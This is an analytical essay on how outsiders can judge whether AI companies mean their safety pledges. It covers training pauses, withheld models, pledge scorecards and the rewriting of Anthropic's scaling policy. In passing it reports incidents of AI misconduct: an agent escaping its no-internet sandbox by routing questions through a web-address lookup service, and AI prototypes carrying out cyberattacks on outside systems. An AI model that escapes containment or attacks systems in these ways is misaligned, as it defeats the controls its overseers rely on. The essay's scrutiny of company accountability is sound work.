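OpenAI's framework explains the Astra restrictions better than it explains the other pauses. Fortune (2026) reported that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing a model's development at the Critical level. But if the two-week pause began in July, it came before OpenAI concluded that Astra was at that level, and the September pause followed an escape. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but by its own account it stopped some work immediately after the attack, so the attack was evidently at least part of the reason.

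The least flattering interpretation is that OpenAI did what its lawyers and security staff would have demanded anyway, then presented the fixes as restraint. It was preparing to go public and needed to reassure investors and governments. Describing Astra's abilities as "critical" also advertised them.

The case for OpenAI's sincerity begins with its handling of Astra. The company itself decides whether a model has reached the Critical level, so it could have delayed that judgment or quietly kept Astra in the category below. Instead it announced its conclusion a day after reaching it. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the company voluntarily informed the administration of the delay. In September OpenAI disclosed the new escape within five days, even though the escape showed that its August improvements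 had been insufficient. An agent that was supposed to have no internet access had sent questions to a public chatbot through the service that looks up web addresses. The incident was much less serious than the Hugging Face attack, but the company still stopped training its most advanced models.

The two-week pause is weak evidence of sincere concern, since an indifferent company in the same legal position would probably have done something similar. Holding back the largest training run could be better evidence, but only if OpenAI had the computing power ready and kept waiting after it had fixed the obvious security problems. According to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026), Altman said that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI "will act unilaterally in the meantime". Outsiders can test this promise, because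 if he means it, OpenAI should accept further delays even when a competitor is about to overtake it.

### Models and findings held back from release

The oldest well-known case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. The company withheld the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce deceptive text, and critics accused it of hype. OpenAI released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. GPT-2 was not yet a product, so OpenAI lost few if any sales by waiting. The reversal isn't evidence of insincerity, because a careful developer should release a model once its fears prove exaggerated.

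Anthropic's decision to hold back Claude in 2022 looks far more expensive. Amodei blames it for the loss of the company's lead in consumer AI. But hardly anyone, including OpenAI, expected ChatGPT to become so popular when it launched that November. Anthropic could only guess at the value of the head start it gave up, so an outsider should weigh what the company expected to lose in 2022, which was probably much less than what it lost.

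After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI disabled an internal prototype that had taken part in it. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* adds that the company had never intended to release the prototype, so disabling it cost no sales.

In the most recent case, Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement, which Anthropic (2026) published on December 5, that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*, reported that the two companies will not publish their methods, and Ma (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027*, reported that they have restricted access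 to the research. The companies are also moving their own systems to newer cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

The companies gave up some scientific credit by withholding the methods. In July, Anthropic had published two other discoveries by its Claude Mythos Preview model. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and another on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic published these results, which could do little immediate harm, and withheld those that could do a lot, as a sincere developer would.

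However, almost any company would have withheld the December findings. Anthropic and OpenAI use the vulnerable cryptography themselves, so publishing an attack would have endangered their own systems and customers. It would also have angered the government. Security researchers routinely give defenders time to fix a flaw before describing it publicly. The announcement was also good publicity, since investors learned from it that the companies' unreleased models could find weaknesses in the mathematics behind internet security. The companies did not seem to be trying to cause alarm, though. According to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026), they and the government coordinated their statements to calm people after a week of conflicting warnings had unsettled markets.

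Withholding the methods is therefore very weak evidence of sincerity, although publishing them would have strongly suggested recklessness. Better evidence will come from when the companies release the models that found the weaknesses, and with what restrictions, because a long delay could cost them a lot of revenue.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

Over fears of misuse, Google withheld its image generator Imagen in 2022, Meta withheld its speech generator Voicebox in 2023, and Microsoft withheld VASA-1, which makes realistic videos of talking faces, in 2024. Fraud and impersonation were good reasons for sincere concern, but a company protecting its brand would also have wanted to avoid a scandal over fake videos. None of the three gave up an established product, and Google later sold versions of Imagen. None of these decisions involved loss of control or mass casualties, so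 they are not good evidence of concern about catastrophic risk. No similar case stands out for xAI.

There is also no well-known case of any of these four companies pausing the training of a frontier model for safety reasons. When OpenAI delayed Astra in August, Axios wrote that the delay could be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. That month, Meta disclosed that a model it was developing had hacked an outside system, and blamed a testing company's mistake. ABC News' report on OpenAI's pause mentions the Meta and Anthropic break-ins, but no pause at either company.

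This difference should not count for much yet. Journalists follow OpenAI and Anthropic especially closely, and both companies advertise their caution. A developer that quietly delayed a model for two months might get no coverage, and its silence would count in its favor because it would have accepted the delay without gaining a reputation for caution. Before concluding that Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft or xAI had no such delays, assessors should check the companies' safety reports and release histories and ask former employees.

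## Score pledges against what was done

Actions that require sacrifice are rare, so outsiders more often have to judge AI companies by their pledges. The basic method is to compare what a company promised with what it did afterward. This is hard because many pledges are vague and most of the evidence comes from the companies themselves.

### Turn each promise into a yes-or-no question

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined a year later. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, to report what the models can and can't do, and to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin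 Klyman and Rishi Bommasani scored all 16 companies in five steps:

1. They divided the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the White House's own wording.
2. For each indicator, they wrote down what a company would have to show to earn the point.
3. They searched for evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. They did not use leaks, news reports or outside analysis.
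4. Two of them separately gave every company a 1 or a 0 on every indicator, which made 480 scores, and recorded their reasons.
5. They compared the results. The two scorers had agreed on 363 of the 480 (76%), and all four authors discussed the rest until they settled on a score.

One indicator comes from a promise to set up "a robust insider threat detection program", meaning a way to catch employees who might steal or leak the weights. A company earned the point if it had such a program for its models or AI services. Anthropic earned it because its safety policy mentions an insider risk program. Amazon did not, because the scorers found no published evidence of a program specific to Nova, its main family of models. Amazon may well watch for disloyal staff anyway, since it runs a huge cloud business. And the mention in Anthropic's policy doesn't show whether its program would catch anyone.

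OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83%), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%. The average was 53% in the revised version of the study. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with a reported average of 17%. That average is based on a score of zero for Palantir, a data analysis company, but the study's detailed table shows Palantir with all three points, which would raise the average to 23%. Either way, at least ten of the 16 companies earned nothing for weight security.

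### What the score leaves out

A score of 0 means the scorers found no adequate public evidence, so the company may still have kept its promise. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company with good security also has reason to say little about it, because the details could help attackers. A low score on weight security is therefore weak evidence of insincerity. It is still some evidence, because at least one company earned each of the three points, and companies can evidently disclose something without revealing much.

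High scores can mislead too. The companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated images and audio, partly because those that make no such models got full marks by default. Anthropic earned four of its 24 points this way, and without those indicators its score would be 20 out of 26, or 77%. Wang and colleagues also credited any step that fitted a commitment, even if the company did something else that contradicted it. Meta, for example, earned a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

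A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure how well a company kept its promise. Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* found that, after a year, most companies were technically keeping most of their pledges, often weakly. The companies had promised to reward outsiders who found flaws in their AI systems. Google, Microsoft and Meta had such programs, but excluded jailbreaks, which are ways of getting around a model's safeguards. OpenAI would probably still have scored a 1 for its promise to test models before release, even though a whistleblower told the Washington Post that it rushed through the tests of GPT-4o in one week and planned the launch party before it knew the results.

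Two careful assessors can also disagree about the same pledge. The independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman told Transformer that OpenAI broke its pledge because its reward program excluded problems with its models, but Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for the program. OpenAI may have changed the program between the two assessments, or the assessors may have understood the pledge differently.

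The score's biggest limitation is that it cannot show whether the pledge changed anything. All 16 companies earned the point for reporting what their models can do, which any company selling a product would want to do anyway. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, while the eight that signed two months later averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, signing early indicated good practice, much as early adoption of incentive plans did in Westphal and Zajac's research, but did not cause it.

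To measure the effect of a pledge, an outsider could compare signers with non-signers, as King and Lenox did for chemical companies. Suppose the signers' scores rose from 40% to 60% after they signed, while those of similar companies that never signed rose from 30% to 45%:

effect of the pledge = (60 − 40) − (45 − 30) = 5 percentage points

The signers improved by 20 points, but they would probably have gained 15 of those points without the pledge. Comparing signers with non-signers would be difficult for the White House pledges, because nearly every large US developer signed.

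### Use expert grades with care

Another approach is to let experts judge the evidence as a whole. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, does this twice a year. For the Summer 2026 edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, covering 37 indicators in six areas. They also sent the companies a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the areas they knew best, and the institute averaged the grades. The table shows the overall grades and those for three of the six areas.

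| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety" covers a company's plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The reviewers also criticized the four leading companies for weakening earlier promises to pause.

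Experts can consider quality, which yes-or-no scoring ignores. But the institute set no fixed weights for the indicators and keeps individual grades confidential, so a reader can't trace a C back to the facts that produced it. Like Wang and colleagues, the institute had to assume that the companies' official reports were true.

Another problem with using the index to judge sincerity is that some of its indicators reward statements. One covers whether a company's leaders publicly acknowledge catastrophic risks. Another records whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until it is safe and has public support. Z.ai is the only one of the nine companies whose chief executive signed that letter, yet it has no published safety framework and got an F for existential safety. Anyone judging whether a company means its warnings should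 set these indicators aside and look at those that record conduct, such as whether outsiders tested a model before its release.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned on catastrophic AI risk, and that several reviewers, including computer scientist Stuart Russell, are very worried about it. A worried panel will probably grade all the companies strictly, which lowers their grades without necessarily changing their ranking. It could also favor companies whose leaders share its worries. For example, the reviewers criticized Mistral's leaders for playing down the risks and ranked the company last. But Mistral also did badly on standard safety benchmarks, whose results don't depend on the reviewers' opinions.

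Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes open models, which anyone can download and modify. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe is risky too. The objection is fair for some indicators, such as whether a developer stops users from removing a model's safeguards by training it further. A developer can hardly do that once users have their own copies. But Mistral has published neither a safety framework nor a whistleblower policy, though it could publish either without closing its models.

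The Future of Life Institute says it also wants the index to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already affecting discussions inside the companies, and that their answers showed "that they care". But a company that cares only about its grade would also have answered. If the index succeeds, the companies may become safer, but a good grade will be weaker evidence of concern.

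### Follow up a promise that had a deadline

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Each company promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. The frameworks were due before the next summit, in France in early 2025, according to the law firm Freshfields. The companies also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risks below those thresholds, as quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

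The promise to publish is easy to check. By late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed frameworks from 12 of the 20 companies. Of the other eight, six had published nothing, IBM had only summarized its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. So 60% of the companies kept this promise, or 70% if IBM and Samsung count. That matches the starting estimate for specific, dated targets in other industries. Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) still had no framework when the institute published its index in July 2026.

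Some companies would have published a framework anyway. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had done so before the summit. Of the other 13 original signers, seven (54%) have published one. The deadline probably influenced them, because several frameworks appeared in the days before the French summit. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, over half of them in 2025.

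Signing made no visible difference in China. None of the three Chinese signers (Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI) had published a framework by late 2025, and neither had DeepSeek or Alibaba, which did not sign. The Future of Life Institute cautions that Chinese companies respond mainly to government rules and standards, so their lack of voluntary policies may be weak evidence of how worried they are.

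The 12 frameworks also scored poorly in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which rated them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard doesn't fully explain the low scores. Many frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" for major decisions like pausing development, and they often don't specify who makes the final decision. Stelling and colleagues concluded that this vague wording makes it hard to tell whether a company has kept its commitments.

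The study's scores measure only what the companies wrote down, so a careful company with a poor document could score badly. The scores also overlap with the AI Safety Index, which took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI, the organization that produced the study. Poor ratings from both are therefore not two independent pieces of evidence that a framework is weak.

### When a company argues that its promise did not apply

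A company has to apply its framework each time it releases a model, and several releases have led to disputes. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes three, using research by the Midas Project, which campaigns on AI companies' conduct.

In August 2025 xAI published a framework with an unusually clear limit. The company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time. The company said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that coding models may pose a greater risk of loss of control, since they often act on their own. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49%, just under the limit.

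The second dispute concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, which OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. Gallagher argues that under the company's framework, this rating required safeguards in case the model pursued unintended aims. OpenAI acknowledged in its safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard. It said the framework was ambiguous, and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work on their own for long periods. It also said it had no robust way to measure that ability. Mowshowitz and Adler, the former OpenAI researcher, thought the wording was clear.

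That same month, Google released an update to Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model. The update scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework promises new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". When the Midas Project asked about these evaluations, Google said that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing ones applied. It later said it had done further evaluations and that they confirmed the model was safe to launch. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. This is plausible but unproven, and Google may have done all the tests it promised without publishing them.

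Similar disputes arose in 2025. Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after releasing the model to the public, and said the first release had been experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a safety report because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

In all five cases, the company argued that its promise did not cover the model or did not require what critics thought it did. Any one of these arguments could be right, and a sincere company will sometimes find that its own rules fit a new case badly. But each argument allowed the company to release its model sooner or with less work, which is the pattern we would expect if the companies' beliefs were self-serving. OpenAI's announcement that Astra might have reached the Critical level is a counterexample. There may be others, because campaign groups look for violations and outsiders hear about few of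 the decisions that went the other way.

The difficulty of keeping a promise can also influence a company's decision about whether a model has reached the threshold that triggers that promise. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's policy, said the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think the company had made unreasonable judgments.

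A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation, and $1 million is tiny for a company with billions of dollars in revenue. A company can also choose which promises the law covers. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed framework to comply with the law, while its fuller policy remained voluntary.

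### A checklist for pledges

Before scoring a pledge, an outsider should ask four questions about it:

- **Is it precise?** Two people who read it separately should agree on what would count as breaking it.
- **Is it dated?** Without a deadline, a company can always say that it is still working on it.
- **Can outsiders check it?** If the only evidence is the company's word, the score measures what the company chose to disclose.
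- **Would the company have done it anyway?** It helps to find out what the company was doing before the pledge, and what similar companies did without one.

The table applies these questions to four of the pledges.

| Pledge | Precise? | Dated? | Checkable? | Done anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up an insider threat program (White House) | Partly | No | Only if the company discloses it | Probably, to protect trade secrets |
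| Publish a safety framework (Seoul) | Yes, but not about its quality | Yes | Yes | Three companies already had |
| Withhold a model that exceeds the company's own risk threshold (Seoul) | Rarely, since most thresholds are vague | No | Hardly | Perhaps, if the danger were obvious |
| Withhold a model that lies too often on MASK (xAI) | Yes, except for which models it covers | Yes, from publication | Yes | Probably not |

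xAI's limit does best on these questions, and it is also the pledge that critics could most easily accuse a company of breaking. If xAI had promised only to "take honesty seriously", nobody could have shown that Grok Code Fast 1 broke the promise. Counting broken promises therefore favors companies that make vague ones. A fairer assessment would give a company some credit for a promise precise enough to break, and would treat a vague promise as almost no evidence, even if the company appears to have kept it.

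## Judge a pledge that was rewritten or withdrawn

A company that finds a precise promise hard to keep can often rewrite it instead of breaking it. The company may have learned something that made the old promise a bad idea. It may have meant the promise but given in to pressure from competitors or investors. Or it may never have intended to keep the promise once that became hard.

A company may rewrite or withdraw a pledge because it learned something, because it gave in to pressure, or because it was never sincere. The new wording can be the same in all three cases, so an outsider has to look at what came before. A company that learned something should be able to name a fact it did not know when it made the pledge. One that gave in to pressure will usually have spent money on keeping the pledge first. One that was never sincere will have spent little and will probably have left itself a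 way out.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the best case to study because it was the first frontier safety framework, other developers modeled theirs on it, and Anthropic has kept its old versions public. There were nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, when the one that Anthropic (2026) lists as current took effect.

### What Anthropic promised in 2023

The original policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. The company grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If it could not put the required level in place in time, it would pause. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research group GovAI, quotes the company's promise "not to train or deploy models capable of causing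 catastrophic harm" without safeguards to keep the risks acceptable.

The promise always had an exception. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In October 2024 it widened the exception so that it could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk. A rival reaching a threshold with weaker safeguards is a much more ordinary event than an imminent catastrophe, so the pledge had become largely conditional 16 months before Anthropic dropped it.

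Many people nevertheless thought the pledge was binding, and Williams and Freund say that Anthropic failed to correct them. This part of the policy's history looks most like reputational signaling because the company, perhaps without planning to, got credit for an unconditional promise while keeping the freedom that the pledge's conditions allowed.

### What version 3.0 removed and added

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, 2026, separates what the company plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

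Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Security strong enough to stop government-backed hackers from stealing a model's weights was a future requirement for the company and is now a recommendation for the industry. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, which cover chemical and biological weapons, and promised to maintain them whatever its competitors do.

It also added three things:

- **A Frontier Safety Roadmap.** This is a public list of safety goals. Anthropic says they are "not hard commitments", but it will report whether it meets them.
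- **Risk Reports.** Every three to six months, the company must assess the overall risk from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain whether the benefits justify it. If it decides to go ahead largely because other developers' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report.
- **External review.** An independent organization must review a Risk Report if the report covers a model that could dramatically speed up research, and if the published version omits so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves.

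According to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the trust's trustees have no financial interest in the company and generally elect a majority of its directors. But the board only has to consult the trust before changing the safety policy, so nobody outside the board can stop another rewrite.

The old pledge was supposed to limit the danger, while the new measures mostly give outsiders more information about it. A report that a model is dangerous protects people only if somebody acts on it.

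### What Anthropic says it learned

Anthropic (2026) gives three main reasons for the rewrite in the post announcing it. First, the thresholds turned out to be much vaguer than the company had expected. For example, its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer show that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials could provide more evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time the trials finish. Second, governments acted more slowly than the company had hoped. Third, some of the later safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND, which judged that protecting model weights against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

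What Anthropic learned after 2023 explains only part of the change. The company does seem to have learned about the problem with testing, since few people had tried to measure such thresholds in 2023. Its disappointment with governments is also plausible. But its central argument, that a careful company should not stop while careless ones continue, was not new. Anthropic already had strong competitors in 2023, and its emergency exception shows that it had thought about reckless ones.

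Anthropic points out that it could have kept the old structure and defined the higher safety levels to be easy to meet. That would have been decoupling, and much harder for outsiders to notice. Announcing the change counts somewhat in the company's favor.

### Would a pause by one company help?

The defense of the rewrite is again the race argument that a company pausing alone would lose its lead to the least careful competitor, and lose its influence over the others. The argument is stronger the more likely the company is to lose its lead by pausing.

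Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10% if a careful company carries on, 5% if it pauses to add safeguards and keeps its lead, and 20% if a careless rival overtakes it. If *p* is the chance that the pause costs the company its lead:

risk after a pause = (1 − *p*) × 5% + *p* × 20% = 5% + *p* × 15%

The pause makes the world safer if *p* is below one third. Now suppose the pause also has a 20% chance of alarming governments into imposing the same safeguards on everyone, which would reduce the risk to 5% whoever leads. The threshold then rises to about 42%.

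The numbers are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Supporters of a lone pause call their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", where "Raise Awareness" refers to the effect on governments. Alexander argued against it in a November essay, and Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, replied. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) sides with the replies on moral grounds. He thinks anyone on track to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do.

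Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also questions how much a company loses by falling behind. Amodei acknowledges that a company that isn't the leader can still raise other companies' standards, though less powerfully. The race argument is strong against a pause of a year or more, but weak against one of a few weeks. OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and was still releasing a leading model by September.

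Critics also argue that a promise a company drops once it becomes a constraint was never a commitment. They are right about its value as a signal, because a pledge to pause constrains a company only if it still holds when pausing would hurt the business, and Anthropic's did not. But this does not show that the company was lying in 2023, because people often make promises sincerely and then find them too hard to keep.

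Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the rewrite, then came to prefer it to the alternatives. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they argue that keeping the pledge and using its exception would have given the company a reason to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They still see a loss, since a pause would have been a credible warning to everyone else. Their argument is persuasive if the company was never going to pause, but in that case the pledge gave little assurance to the people who trusted it before 2026.

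### Commitments that depend on rivals

In an appendix to version 3.0, Anthropic explains when its competitors' conduct would oblige it to do more. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that could fit two years of AI progress into one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | A strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
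| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk | Safeguards at least as good as theirs | Yes |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The table has no row for a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards, so Anthropic would be free to continue rather than pause. Its leaders say they fear this situation, and it is the one in which a pause pledge would be hardest to keep.

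Other developers reached similar positions earlier. In February 2025 Google DeepMind revised its framework to describe some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption might depend on whether others adopted them too. Anthropic's rewrite came a year later and caused much more anger, probably because Anthropic had promised more.

In April 2025 OpenAI gave itself permission to lower its safeguards if another developer released a dangerous system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI must confirm that the other developer has released such a system, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the other developer.

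The definition of the highest risk level in Meta's February 2025 framework has a similar effect to a clause about rivals, though the framework has no separate clause of that kind. Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it could not reduce the danger. If a rival's model already made the same attack possible, Meta could argue that its own model did not uniquely enable the attack, and continue development without revising its framework or telling anyone.

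OpenAI's clause is the easiest to check, because the company has to announce when it uses the clause. Google DeepMind's is the broadest. OpenAI has to keep its safeguards until it has confirmed that a competitor lacks them, while Anthropic has to add safeguards only when it has strong evidence about its competitors. Developers guard their methods closely, so a company will usually be unsure about its competitors, and in that case OpenAI's wording still requires the safeguards while Anthropic's makes them optional. Anthropic's old exception worked more like OpenAI's.

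All these clauses fit conditional concern, but a company that wanted an excuse would write such a clause too. A sincere company should be willing to keep its clause narrow and to disclose when it invokes it.

### When Anthropic met its research threshold

The change mattered soon afterward, on November 10, 2026, when Anthropic wrote in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the threshold requires a doubling in the pace of AI progress, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of it. The company can meet the threshold by observing the doubling or by expecting it. A day before the amendment, Anthropic had judged, though without certainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos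 5.2, did not meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

Outside reviewers had already suspected that the threshold was close. In August Anthropic had reported that progress was less than twice as fast. METR, which saw the unpublished version of that report, calculated a speedup factor of 1.97 from the company's figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not crossed it.

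Before February, if a model could fit two years of progress into one, Anthropic would have had to secure it against government-backed hackers, or else pause or use its exception. The company based its November finding partly on models it had not yet built, so that duty might not have applied yet, but it would have been close.

The new policy does not require a pause. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to pursue ambitious security projects, to keep records of all its critical AI development and have AI systems search them for suspicious behavior, and to test systematically whether its models have dangerous aims. Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" and would report further.

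On November 30 the company took two steps that were not in those plans. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic delayed pre-training, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied with its safety progress by then. It will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to help build better ones. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He said it had let the company move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 problems in its internal systems. He presented these measures as first steps toward a law he was proposing.

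The law would require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. Häggström said Anthropic's 14-day wait was so inadequate that he was almost speechless. He calculated that if six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control, the waits would delay that by 6 × 14 = 84 days. Anthropic describes its wait as an experiment and may lengthen it.

The training delay is better evidence than the waiting period. It lasts longer, and Amodei says the company was not forced to accept it. It also goes against Mowshowitz's October reading of the prospectus, that Anthropic would not slow down on its own. But outsiders do not know how much the company gave up. It could have used the computing power for something else in the meantime, and its shares were up about 8% in early trading that day. Amodei also announced the delay less than two weeks after the organizers of the MisAnthropic Statement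 had attacked the company for dropping its promise to pause.

### Four tests for a revised pledge

An outsider can ask when the change came, whether it saved money, whether any safeguard became stricter, and whether the company then sought rules that bind everyone. For Anthropic, the answers seem to fit a company that meant its promise and gave in to pressure better than one that was lying from the start.

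A company that changes a rule long before it applies is more likely to have learned something than one that changes it just before it would apply. Anthropic wrote in February that the situation it feared, in which careful developers pause while others continue, had not yet arisen. But two weeks earlier, according to its policy page (2026), the company had found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that threshold would have required Anthropic to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risk of its models pursuing dangerous aims. Version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of sabotage by its newest model the same day, so it was not simply avoiding the work.

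Two earlier changes had similar timing. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of tests three days late, admitted it, and extended the interval between tests from three months to six, arguing that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In May 2025, the month it put the ASL-3 protections into effect, it exempted itself from protecting model weights against sophisticated insiders. It argued that theft by a few skilled employees would add little to the risks those protections addressed. Both explanations are reasonable, but each time a rule became easier to meet just as the company had to meet it, a pattern that self-serving belief would also produce.

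Dropping the pause pledge could save Anthropic an enormous amount of money, while writing risk reports costs it little. This is evidence against the company's sincerity, but its earlier spending is evidence in its favor. To meet the ASL-3 standard, it developed systems to block dangerous biological requests, and it has kept improving them. A company that had never meant to keep its policy would more likely have concluded that none of its models needed these systems.

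**Stricter safeguards.** Version 3.1, in April 2026, clarified that Anthropic remained free to pause, which adds nothing because any company can do that. Version 3.2 was an improvement because it let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request external reviews and approve the reviewers. Anthropic has also met some of its goals. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), in October it finished building an automated system for finding weaknesses in its safeguards, almost three months early, though the company itself judged that it had met this goal.

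External review has become more independent, but it still has limits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) or removed any passage, though it did neither. By November, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) to report that Anthropic had withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that this evidence could speed up other developers. Readers therefore know how much evidence is missing but still cannot check the conclusion.

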